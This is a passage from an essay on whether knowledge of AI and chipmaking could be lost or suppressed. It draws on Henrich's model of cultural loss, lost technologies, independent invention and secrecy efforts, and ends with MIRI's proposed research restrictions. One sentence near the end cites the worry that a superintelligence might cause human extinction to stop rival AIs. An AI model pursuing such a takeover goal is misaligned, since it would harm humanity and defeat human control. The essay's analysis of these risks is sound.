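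The problems were also tidier than real research. Each ran on one chip and came with a quick, reliable way to score progress, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They found no entirely new method among the 540 submissions they checked, and the human researchers did not invent one either. Rebuilding a known technology takes less invention than advancing it, so this limit matters less for survivors than for a company at the frontier.

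Models do worse on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another test of judgement, which asks them which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. This result and the *TasteVal* result can both be right, because *TasteVal* measures how experiments turned out rather than agreement with people's opinions. Together they suggest that models have learned how to improve a given system more fully than how to decide what to work on.

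No existing test of AI models covers the work an engineer did during the OPT-175B run, watching nearly a thousand chips and deciding at night whether to intervene. Companies have the records a model would need to learn this work, and their own models may already be good at it. If so, the skill would be in files, but outsiders can't copy them.

A model is also useless for preserving knowledge unless someone can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk that a person could hide in a drawer. Holding them all in memory at once takes 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus the machines, cables, software and electricity to run the chips together. The owner could use fewer chips by storing the weights less precisely or loading them in pieces, but the answers would be worse or much slower.

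Running a model takes far less money and skill than making one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that one copy of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240 of rented compute. An excellent computer science graduate who had taken one relevant course could set it up in about three months. Someone with one working laptop could run a much smaller model. It would contain less information, but a beginner could still learn the basic method from it.

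None of this would do much to preserve the skill of making chips. *TasteVal* covers work done entirely on a computer, where a model can try something and see the result within hours. A model can repeat what people have published about EUV machines, but ASML limits its most sensitive knowledge to selected employees, and some of what they know is how to do things by hand and by eye. The files that hold AI researchers' skill therefore need chips to run, and most of the skill of making those chips is still held by people.

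## How technologies have disappeared and returned

A population may lose a skill because it has too few people, even when nobody is trying to destroy it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland when Europeans arrived. He argued that rising seas had left too few people on the island to keep the hardest crafts going.

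### Henrich's model of lost skill

The model describes how one skill, such as making fishing nets, passes from generation to generation. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or a good idea.

Two numbers describe the results. The copying loss, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied. The spread, β, measures how much the learners' results differ. Henrich assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Because of that tail, the average result is better than the most common one by εβ, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The change in skill from one generation to the next then follows in three steps:

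1. Among *N* people, the best is on average β ln *N* more skilled than the group's average.
2. If everyone copied the best person perfectly, the average would therefore rise by β ln *N*.
3. Copying is imperfect, so learners end up on average α − εβ below the person they copied.

Putting these together gives

change in average skill = β ln *N* − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens when ln *N* = α/β − ε. The population below which skill declines is therefore

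*N** = exp(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The threshold is about 1,700 people for a ratio of 8 and about 91,000 for a ratio of 12. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

*N* counts only people who learn the skill from one another. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, excluded children, and allowed for men and women doing different work. This left about 1,000 people, or 800 without those too old to take up new practices. For a craft with a ratio of 8, average skill would rise by 0.87β per generation with 4,000 learners but fall by 0.52β with 1,000. An easier craft with a ratio of 6 would keep improving in both cases. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while other crafts disappeared.

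It also offers a reason why lost crafts might stay lost for thousands of years. A gifted person could reinvent a hard skill, but unless the society had enough people to pass it on, the next few generations would copy it badly and lose it again.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the Australian mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more. The clearest sign that Tasmanians lost a technology comes from Rocky Cape. Stone tools there outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 four thousand years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared too, although one archaeologist has suggested that they had come from the stomachs of seals.

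Henrich did not think the cold could explain the difference. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or colder climate but had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn canoes. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, replied that the bone point is the only kind of tool that archaeologists can show Tasmanians stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make, whereas Henrich's model predicts that the hardest crafts are lost first. Vaesen and colleagues also call the canoes that Tasmanians still made seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts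 that women usually had to swim beside and pull.

Vaesen and colleagues also objected that the result depends on learners copying the most skilled person. If they copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, a larger population does not increase skill. Six of eight field studies that compared population with other possible causes of complex tools, such as an unreliable food supply, found no effect of population. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* mentions a suggestion that the link may hold better for farming societies than for hunter-gatherers.

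Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that children often learn from their parents first and then from someone better. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, the equation becomes

change in average skill = *p* × [−α + β(ε + ln *N*)]

The threshold is the same for any *p* above zero, where *p* is the chance that a learner copies the best person, but a small *p* makes the decline very slow. A loss that would take 100 years if learners always copied the best person would take 2,000 if they did so one time in twenty. Henrich and colleagues also pointed out that a census does not measure how many people share what they know. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper because it needed a detailed review, and added that little in the theory depended on this one example.

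Tasmania doesn't give the model much support, since the best-documented loss was of something easy to make. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that critics have also pointed to small populations that kept very complex technology. It is still plausible that a skill with few practitioners is easier to lose. But Henrich's paper does not measure α or β for any real craft, and he hoped archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. The thresholds of 1,700 and 91,000 show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of how many chip engineers the world needs.

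Henrich's paper also describes a loss that people partly reversed. The Torres Islanders, in the Pacific, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only flimsy bamboo rafts. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the skill of making canoes. Some of them had begun to recover it by the mid-nineteenth century, though their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not leave the local island group. The islands had plenty of wood, and the islanders almost certainly had a use for good canoes.

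### Experiments on group size

Researchers have also tested the effect of group size in the laboratory. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a short video on toolmaking and then played 15 rounds of a computer game. In each round, they drew either an arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder. The computer scored each drawing by how much food the tool would catch, and the students then saw their teammates' designs and scores.

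Most students began by drawing worse tools than those in the video. By the end, the groups of 8 and 16 were drawing tools at least as good as the video's. Groups of these two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups may level off.

Larger groups were also more likely to keep making nets, and their size could explain much of that, even if their members were no cleverer. In a later exchange, *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a person playing alone would have had an 80 percent chance of drawing only arrowheads by the last round. If each of a group's *N* members independently had the same chance, the probability that at least one still made nets would be 1 − 0.8^*N*, which is 36 percent for a pair and 97 percent for a group of 16.

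Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse than smaller ones. Derex objected to how they had estimated an individual's chance of sticking to the simple task. By his own count, members of larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, though the difference could have been due to chance. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated the experiment with 482 men, and larger groups again did better.

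In another experiment, by Muthukrishna and colleagues, each newcomer could learn a task such as tying complex knots from either one earlier participant or five. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that performance improved much more over successive generations when newcomers had five possible teachers. But most of these newcomers chose to watch only one, so the larger group seems to have helped by letting them learn from a better teacher.

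Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, tested what happens when learners can't choose whom to learn from. They had 543 students make paper planes. Some worked alone and built eight planes each. The others were placed in chains of eight generations, and each built one plane after looking at every plane made by one, two or four people in the generation before. Between the first generation and the eighth, the average flight distance increased by 1.21 metres with one predecessor and by 0.22 metres with two, but fell by 0.23 metres with four. The students who worked alone improved by 1.38 metres.

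The larger groups had better planes to copy, but their members copied less closely, perhaps because they could not remember so many designs. In Henrich's terms, increasing the population size (*N*) may also have increased the skill lost in copying (α). A society with many experts would then benefit from them only if learners could tell which ones to follow.

The success of the students who worked alone is encouraging for people who have to start again without a teacher. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* likewise found that people who kept practising alone greatly outperformed chains of learners. But anyone can test a paper plane in seconds. Training a small AI model gives a result within hours, which still allows a lot of trial and error, while a new chipmaking process can take years to get right.

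### What writing and code change

In Henrich's model each generation copies living people, so errors build up. A written record lets learners go back to the original. Suppose every generation works from the same record, which describes a level of skill *R*. The average learner will then reach

*R* − α + εβ

This level is below *R* if the skill is hard to learn, but it does not depend on *N* and is the same in the tenth generation as in the first. Even a small group could maintain that level as long as its members had the record and could read it.

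Clearer teaching might also help, even without a permanent record. If it halved α and left β alone, a craft with an α/β ratio of 8 would need about 31 people instead of 1,700. But a manual that made everyone work the same way would reduce β too. If it halved both, the number of people needed would not change, because the group would make fewer mistakes but also fewer lucky discoveries.

For the text of a program, α is practically zero, because computers copy files exactly. The formula then gives a threshold of less than one person (0.56). Karpathy's 200-line microgpt will not get worse even if few programmers are left to read it.

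Software can be lost or stop running. Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from papers published between 2010 and 2015, and tried to use the original software. One of the original teams could no longer find its program, another program was no longer available, and two more experiments had used software or versions that were no longer supported. Camerer's team recreated all four, one of them on paper instead of a screen. For another, it had to settle details that the published paper left unclear, and the new version broke down 21 times during the experiment.

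All this happened within about seven years of publication, while most of the original authors were alive to answer questions. People who recovered nanochat from an archive in fifty years might face the same problem on a larger scale, but they could still learn the method from the code and rewrite it for whatever machines they had.

*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* argues that dividing work among specialised guilds might let a society hold more complex skills but also make it more likely to lose them. Henrich's formula accounts for the greater risk. If 10,000 people all practise one craft, they can sustain a ratio of up to about 9.8. If they divide into ten trades of 1,000, each trade can sustain only about 7.5. Specialists get more practice, which should lower α and offset some of this loss. But chipmaking is so specialised that only one company makes the mirrors for the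 most advanced machines, and no other group could carry on the trade if that company failed.

### Lost recipes, lost suppliers and lost demand

People often call a technology lost when only part of what it needed is gone. Roman concrete, Damascus steel and the Saturn V rocket's engines are well-known examples, and each disappeared for a different mix of reasons.

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that could set under water. They used concrete for harbours and for the 43-metre-wide dome of the Pantheon in Rome. The architect Vitruvius wrote down proportions for the mixture in the first century BC, and his book survived because medieval scribes copied it. The recipe was still available after the western empire collapsed, but hardly anybody had the money or the need to build on that scale, and the trade in volcanic ash shrank.

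The recipe also turned out to be incomplete. In 2023, a team led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied small white lumps of lime in old Roman concrete, which many people had attributed to careless mixing. The team concluded that the builders had mixed in quicklime, a step Vitruvius does not describe, which heats up as it reacts with water, and that the lumps could later dissolve and fill cracks. Engineers had already developed alternatives without this knowledge. In the 1750s, John Smeaton needed a mortar for a lighthouse off the English coast and found by experiment that limestone containing clay makes a lime that hardens under water. Later inventors developed modern cement, which differs from the Roman kind and is now far more common than Roman concrete ever was.

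Smiths in the Middle East made Damascus steel blades, which have a rippled surface, from ingots of Indian steel, but the craft had died out by the nineteenth century. In the 1990s, the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made blades with the same pattern and found that it depended on tiny traces of metals such as vanadium. They suggested that the craft died out because the smiths ran out of ingots made from the right ore. If so, the smiths could have followed their method exactly and still failed, without knowing why. Fogbank also depended on an impurity that its makers had not noticed.

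NASA last launched a Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, in 1973. It kept the plans on microfilm, despite a popular story that it lost them. Around 2012, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart one of the rocket's F-1 engines, scanned the pieces, and fired the section that drives the fuel pumps. They found that the original builders had adjusted each engine by hand in ways that the drawings did not show. Anyone who wanted an exact copy would also have to find suppliers for 1960s parts that nobody makes anymore.

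The Saturn V went out of production mainly because NASA had no missions for more of the rockets and stopped ordering them in 1968. When NASA wanted to send people to the Moon again, it designed another rocket, the Space Launch System, which first flew in 2022 and produces more thrust at launch than the Saturn V did.

In all three cases, people later found a way to do what the technology had done, using a different method for concrete and rockets. Survivors who wanted AI would not need to reproduce GPT-3 or Olmo 3 exactly either. There would probably still be demand, since they would remember how useful AI had been. Their worst problem would be a lack of suppliers, especially of chips, which are much harder to replace than volcanic ash.

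### Inventing the same thing again

Schell argued that people could rediscover a lost scientific finding because the facts it describes are still there. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had given evidence for a similar idea. It lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a society has the parts it requires, as the steamboat did once people had boats and steam engines.

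The list of independent inventions can't show what share of inventions would happen again, because it leaves out those that happened only once. Some of the paired inventions are only roughly the same. The inventors also usually lived at about the same time and had read many of the same books, so they drew on shared knowledge even though they worked independently. The list suggests that people can replace a missing piece of a science when they still have the rest, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have lost the rest too.

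Backpropagation, the backwards calculation that microgpt uses to adjust its weights, is an example from machine learning. Its central idea, the chain rule, goes back to Leibniz in the seventeenth century. In the early 1960s, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used a similar calculation to plan the best paths for aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method in a 1970 thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each rediscovered it in the mid-1980s. It became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986 with experiments showing that networks could learn useful things this way.

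People who wanted to train neural networks rediscovered backpropagation several times within about fifteen years, although it was already in print. If every description of it disappeared, somebody who knew calculus and had a computer would very probably find it again. But the chain rule was known for almost three centuries before anyone used it this way, because no computer could do the arithmetic.

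### Knowing that a thing is possible

Survivors would also know that AI had worked. In 1940 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called it "stimulus diffusion" when the idea of an invention spreads without the details. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, could not read English, but he had seen that white people could send messages with marks on paper. By about 1821 he had created symbols for the syllables of Cherokee, and many Cherokee speakers soon learned to read. Similarly, Galileo built his first telescope in 1609 after hearing that a Dutch one existed.

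Europeans took much longer to reproduce porcelain, Kroeber's other main example. They had been buying it from China in quantity since the sixteenth century, so they knew it could be made and could examine as many finished pieces as they liked. But they did not make true porcelain until 1708, when a team in Saxony found the right clay and a way to fire it hot enough. Galileo could buy lenses and try different combinations within days, while the potters had to find an unknown material and build better kilns, and they could not learn how to do either from finished pieces.

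This suggests that knowing AI is possible would help a great deal with the software and much less with the chips. A used chip is like the teacup, because people can see that it works and even look at its circuits under a microscope without learning how to print them.

### Machine learning from mathematics alone

Suppose survivors had working computers and university mathematics, but every machine learning paper and program was gone, along with everyone trained in the field. They might remember that the successful systems were large networks of simple units, trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and that bigger ones did better. Those facts would rule out most of what earlier researchers tried.

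They could then try to train a network by changing one weight slightly, running the whole network again to see whether the error fell, and repeating this for each weight. Each adjustment of microgpt's weights would take 4,192 extra runs, which is slow but possible. For a model with billions of weights it would be hopeless, so anyone who tried this obvious method would have a strong reason to look for a better one. Backpropagation gets the same information for all the weights using roughly as much computation as two or three runs.

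The next difficulty would be training networks with many layers, because the signals used to adjust the early layers tend to fade or grow out of control. Over many years, researchers learned to choose better starting weights, use simpler units, and add shortcuts that let information skip layers. Two groups published versions of the shortcut within months of each other in 2015, which suggests it was not hard to find once computers were fast enough to make very deep networks worth trying. The transformer followed in 2017, 31 years after the best-known paper on backpropagation.

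Survivors would probably need far less than 31 years. Researchers spent much of that time waiting for faster chips and more data, and for most of it few people believed that large networks were worth the money. Survivors also would not have to rediscover the transformer, because older designs can learn language too, though they make poorer use of modern chips. A few good mathematicians and programmers might train a small language model within a year or two, but this is an untested guess.

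A large model would take longer to rebuild because the knowledge it needs is more like the recipe for porcelain than like backpropagation. The survivors could not derive from mathematics which web pages to discard or how fast to adjust the weights of a very large model. They would have to learn these things by training models and observing the results, and Denain and Wu found that such experiments use most of the compute that developers spend on research. A small model would require perhaps a dozen ideas, most of which somebody with the right training could work out, but a frontier model would require repeating years of expensive trial and error.

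### Knowledge after a collapse

Writers on the collapse of civilisation usually consider a worse case, in which most people have died and the factories have stopped. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that the survivors would probably rebuild. He pointed out that isolated peoples have independently created civilisations at least seven times, and that survivors would start with domesticated crops and animals and the materials left in ruined cities. Reforging iron from old railings, for example, is much easier than smelting it from ore.

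Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to restarting agriculture, medicine and industry. It starts from the problem that modern knowledge is divided among so many people that no small group would have enough of it. The designer Thomas Thwaites had shown how serious this problem is when he tried to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. He had help from shops, libraries and experts, but after he had spent nine months and about £1,200, the toaster worked for a few seconds and then burned out.

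Recovery might also be slower in some ways than the first industrial revolution. William MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people have already burned much of the easiest coal to reach, which could make it harder to industrialise again. AI would come very late in the recovery, after reliable electricity, pure chemicals and precise machine tools. If reaching that point took two centuries, nobody who had trained a model would still be alive, and most digital files would have decayed long before. People would then depend on printed books and on archives like GitHub's film in the Arctic.

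Those records would be useful only if people could still read, and Greek history shows that a society can lose literacy. Scribes in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece used a script called Linear B, mostly to keep accounts of goods such as sheep, oil and bronze. When the palaces burned around 1200 BC, the scribes had no more accounts to keep, and writing disappeared from mainland Greece for about 400 years. Thousands of clay tablets survived, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. Literacy is far more widespread today, so survivors would be much less likely to lose it altogether. They could more easily lose the ability to follow a paper on neural networks, which takes years of education to acquire and would not help them grow food.

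The Greeks regained writing around 800 BC by adapting the alphabet of their neighbours, the Phoenicians. After a worldwide collapse, survivors might have no such neighbours and would then have to rely on old records or reinvention. The history of mathematics suggests that reinvention is possible. Archimedes found areas and volumes by imagining shapes cut into infinitely thin slices, and explained his reasoning in a work called *The Method*. In the thirteenth century a scribe scraped the ink off the only known copy and reused the parchment for a prayer book. When the scholar Johan Heiberg deciphered the faint text in 1906, it was of great interest to historians, but mathematicians had developed calculus without it more than two hundred years earlier.

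## Attempts to suppress knowledge by secrecy, law and force

Most of the lost technologies described so far disappeared through neglect, or because people stopped needing them. Governments have also tried to suppress technical knowledge by classifying it, blocking its publication, and dismissing or killing the people who had it. These efforts have often delayed the spread of knowledge, especially when only a few people had it, but they have rarely contained a useful idea permanently.

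### Secrecy around nuclear weapons

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. In 1939, months after German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on it. A French team refused, but by 1940 American physicists were withholding important results, including a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for reactors. German physicists tested graphite, got a misleading result and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

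In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from this that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing fissile material secret, unless officials decided that publication would do no harm. People call such information "born secret", because the law applies even to someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the law as a precedent for restricting AI research.

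The best-known challenge to this rule came in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. Five governments had built such bombs by then. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written the article from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March, district judge Robert Warren blocked publication at the government's request. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes advanced industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

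The magazine asked the court to lift the ban, arguing that the article's three main ideas were already public (later ruling, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). An investigator for the defence had found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It was there because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November (*The Secret That Exploded*, Today in Civil Liberties History). The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the government may classify an idea that a private citizen has thought of independently.

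The ban delayed the article by about half a year and drew far more attention to it. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Readers still lacked fissile material, a weapons laboratory and detailed designs, which have largely stayed secret.

### Encryption code in a printed book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Between 1969 and 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, secretly worked out how two people could communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a key. American academics reinvented this method, called public-key encryption, and published it in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, when the method was already in common use.

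By the 1990s thousands of mathematicians and programmers around the world understood encryption. The American government classed strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. According to Scher and colleagues, the government used these rules until 1996 to hold back wider development and use of encryption. It also imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on encryption patents over the decades.

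In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. The US government investigated the export for about three years and closed the case without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. The government did not stop the export of printed books, which had strong constitutional protection as speech. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version's code, corrected the scanning errors and turned the text back into a working program.

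In 1994 the US State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but refused permission to export a disk containing code printed in the book, even though anyone abroad could type in the code from the printed pages.

Export rules did affect what ordinary people used. American companies sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad until the government relaxed the rules in 2000. The law could influence a company that wanted to sell millions of copies, but it could do little to stop a volunteer with a scanner.

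The basic method for training an AI model would easily fit in a printed book, since Karpathy's microgpt, which implements it, fills about four pages. Printing the 2.8 terabytes of weights for Kimi K3, a trained frontier model, would take almost a billion pages at 3,000 characters a page, so a hard disk would be a more practical way to smuggle them.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories finished experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. To learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that publishing the details would help someone start a pandemic.

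At first very few people had those details, mainly the two teams, the editors and reviewers at the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and some officials, though Fouchier had described his results at a conference. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the information someone would need to repeat the work. The journals held the papers back while governments discussed the matter. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments. It was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

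The plan failed largely because nobody could agree on who should see the missing parts. Health laboratories in countries with the virus had good reason to want them, but sharing them that widely would have made them hard to keep secret. In February experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and then granted one. Both papers were in print by June 2012.

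Censorship was more likely to work here than with encryption, because the results were new and few people knew them. But the scientists wanted to publish, the board could only advise, and the delay lasted only months. Governments had more influence over whether such experiments continued. From 2014 to 2017 the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make dangerous viruses spread more easily, but anyone could still read the earlier papers.

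### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Removing scientists also removes the skills they never wrote down. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared the effects of losing people and of losing buildings and equipment.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and in the 1940s Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost much of their staff while others lost nobody, and the bombs damaged a different set of departments. Because neither loss happened as a result of a department's research already going badly, Waldinger could estimate the effect of each by comparing the research output of affected and unaffected departments.

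Waldinger (2016) found in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* that losing 10 percent of a department's human capital (the scientists and their skills) reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the larger drop would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Losing star scientists did far more damage. The effect of the bombing did not last, but the effect of the dismissals was still present in 1980.

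The study measures new research, so a fall in output does not mean that departments forgot what they knew. Many dismissed scientists also took their knowledge to other countries. The University of Tübingen dismissed the physicist Hans Bethe in 1933, and ten years later he was leading the theoretical work on the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos.

The comparison between people and buildings may not hold for AI. In a summary for the LSE, Waldinger warned that modern research relies much more on expensive equipment. A department could move its seminars to another building after a raid, but an AI company could not train a frontier model without its chips. However, *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) supports the German study, attributing most of the fall in Ukrainian research since the Russian invasion to the loss of scientists.

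In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied what happens when a leading scientist dies but the institutions survive. They followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The decline depended more on whether they had worked on similar ideas to the scientist who died than on whether they had worked nearby, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

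A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), looked at the fields of 452 star scientists who had died. After a star's death, collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. So the death of a leading expert can hurt a research group while bringing new people into the field, at least when trained people and grants are available.

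### What Iran still knew after its scientists were killed

Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists during a twelve-day war in June 2025, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). Iran has long said that its nuclear programme is peaceful, and American intelligence agencies had judged that it was not actively pursuing a bomb. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, argued that losing the whole group would delay any weapons programme by quite a number of years.

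Other officials and analysts thought the work could resume. Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expected that blueprints would survive and that less qualified scientists would "get the job done eventually".

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, objected in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* that knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed". Iran's nuclear programme was so secretive, it argued, that perhaps only a few people knew how all the latest work fitted together. Israel had destroyed a copy of the programme's archive and threatened scientists who might take over. The group therefore expected a much slower recovery than after earlier killings of individual scientists.

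Its biographies of the dead also give a reason to think that much of their knowledge survived. Ten of the eleven whom the Israeli military named had held university posts, and some had supervised many theses. Kondratyeva (2026) of the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in December 2026 that students of the killed professors were now working as engineers. Eslami had an obvious interest in saying so, and Israeli officials had an interest in describing the killings as a success.

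Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of knowledge. Shortly after the June strikes, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warned that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months (Daily Sabah, *Iran can't 'disinvent' nuclear tech, may soon resume enrichment*). In March 2026, during a second war, he said "You cannot unlearn what you've learned" (The Jerusalem Post). He was talking about enrichment, which Iran had done on an industrial scale. The Institute for Science and International Security was mostly concerned with weapon design, which far fewer Iranians had worked on, so it could be right about design even if Grossi was right about enrichment.

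Having the knowledge did not lead Iran to rebuild its programme. In CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived" of Iran's nuclear capabilities*, Grossi said the IAEA had seen no major effort to restore enrichment before the second round of strikes. America's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, gave the Senate a similar assessment. Iran still had technical expertise, surviving centrifuges and about 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026). Nobody can yet separate the effect of the killings from the effects of the damage to facilities, the threat of further attacks and Iran's own decisions.

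Killing scientists can also make a government more determined. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment and less monitoring if sanctions continued. Agahi prefers what the United States did when the Soviet Union collapsed, which was to help fund civilian work for former weapons scientists so that they would have less reason to sell the knowledge they still had.

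### Proposals to restrict AI research

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that American officials considered classifying the mathematics behind AI. He met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and described the meetings on a podcast that December, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). By his account, they discouraged him from funding AI start-ups because they expected a few large companies to work closely with the government. When he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with AI.

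TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "true" in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. But Sacks had not served in the Biden administration, so his support is weak evidence of what its officials said.

In the 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each classified research on controlled fusion, a possible source of electricity. When they declassified it in 1958, they found that their scientists had independently tried some of the same designs. Secrecy had kept the research inside governments but had not stopped it. This Cold War comparison has limits, because the chain rule and the transformer are already public. A government today could not hide them, though it could classify AI methods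 that nobody has published.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposes an international agreement to restrict new research. It wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. One danger Scher and colleagues mention is that such an AI might cause human extinction "to prevent humans from making powerful competing AIs". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the plan to agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

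Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits large training runs and restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly improve general AI systems or reduce the compute they need
- ways to train such systems on scattered computers, outside monitored sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

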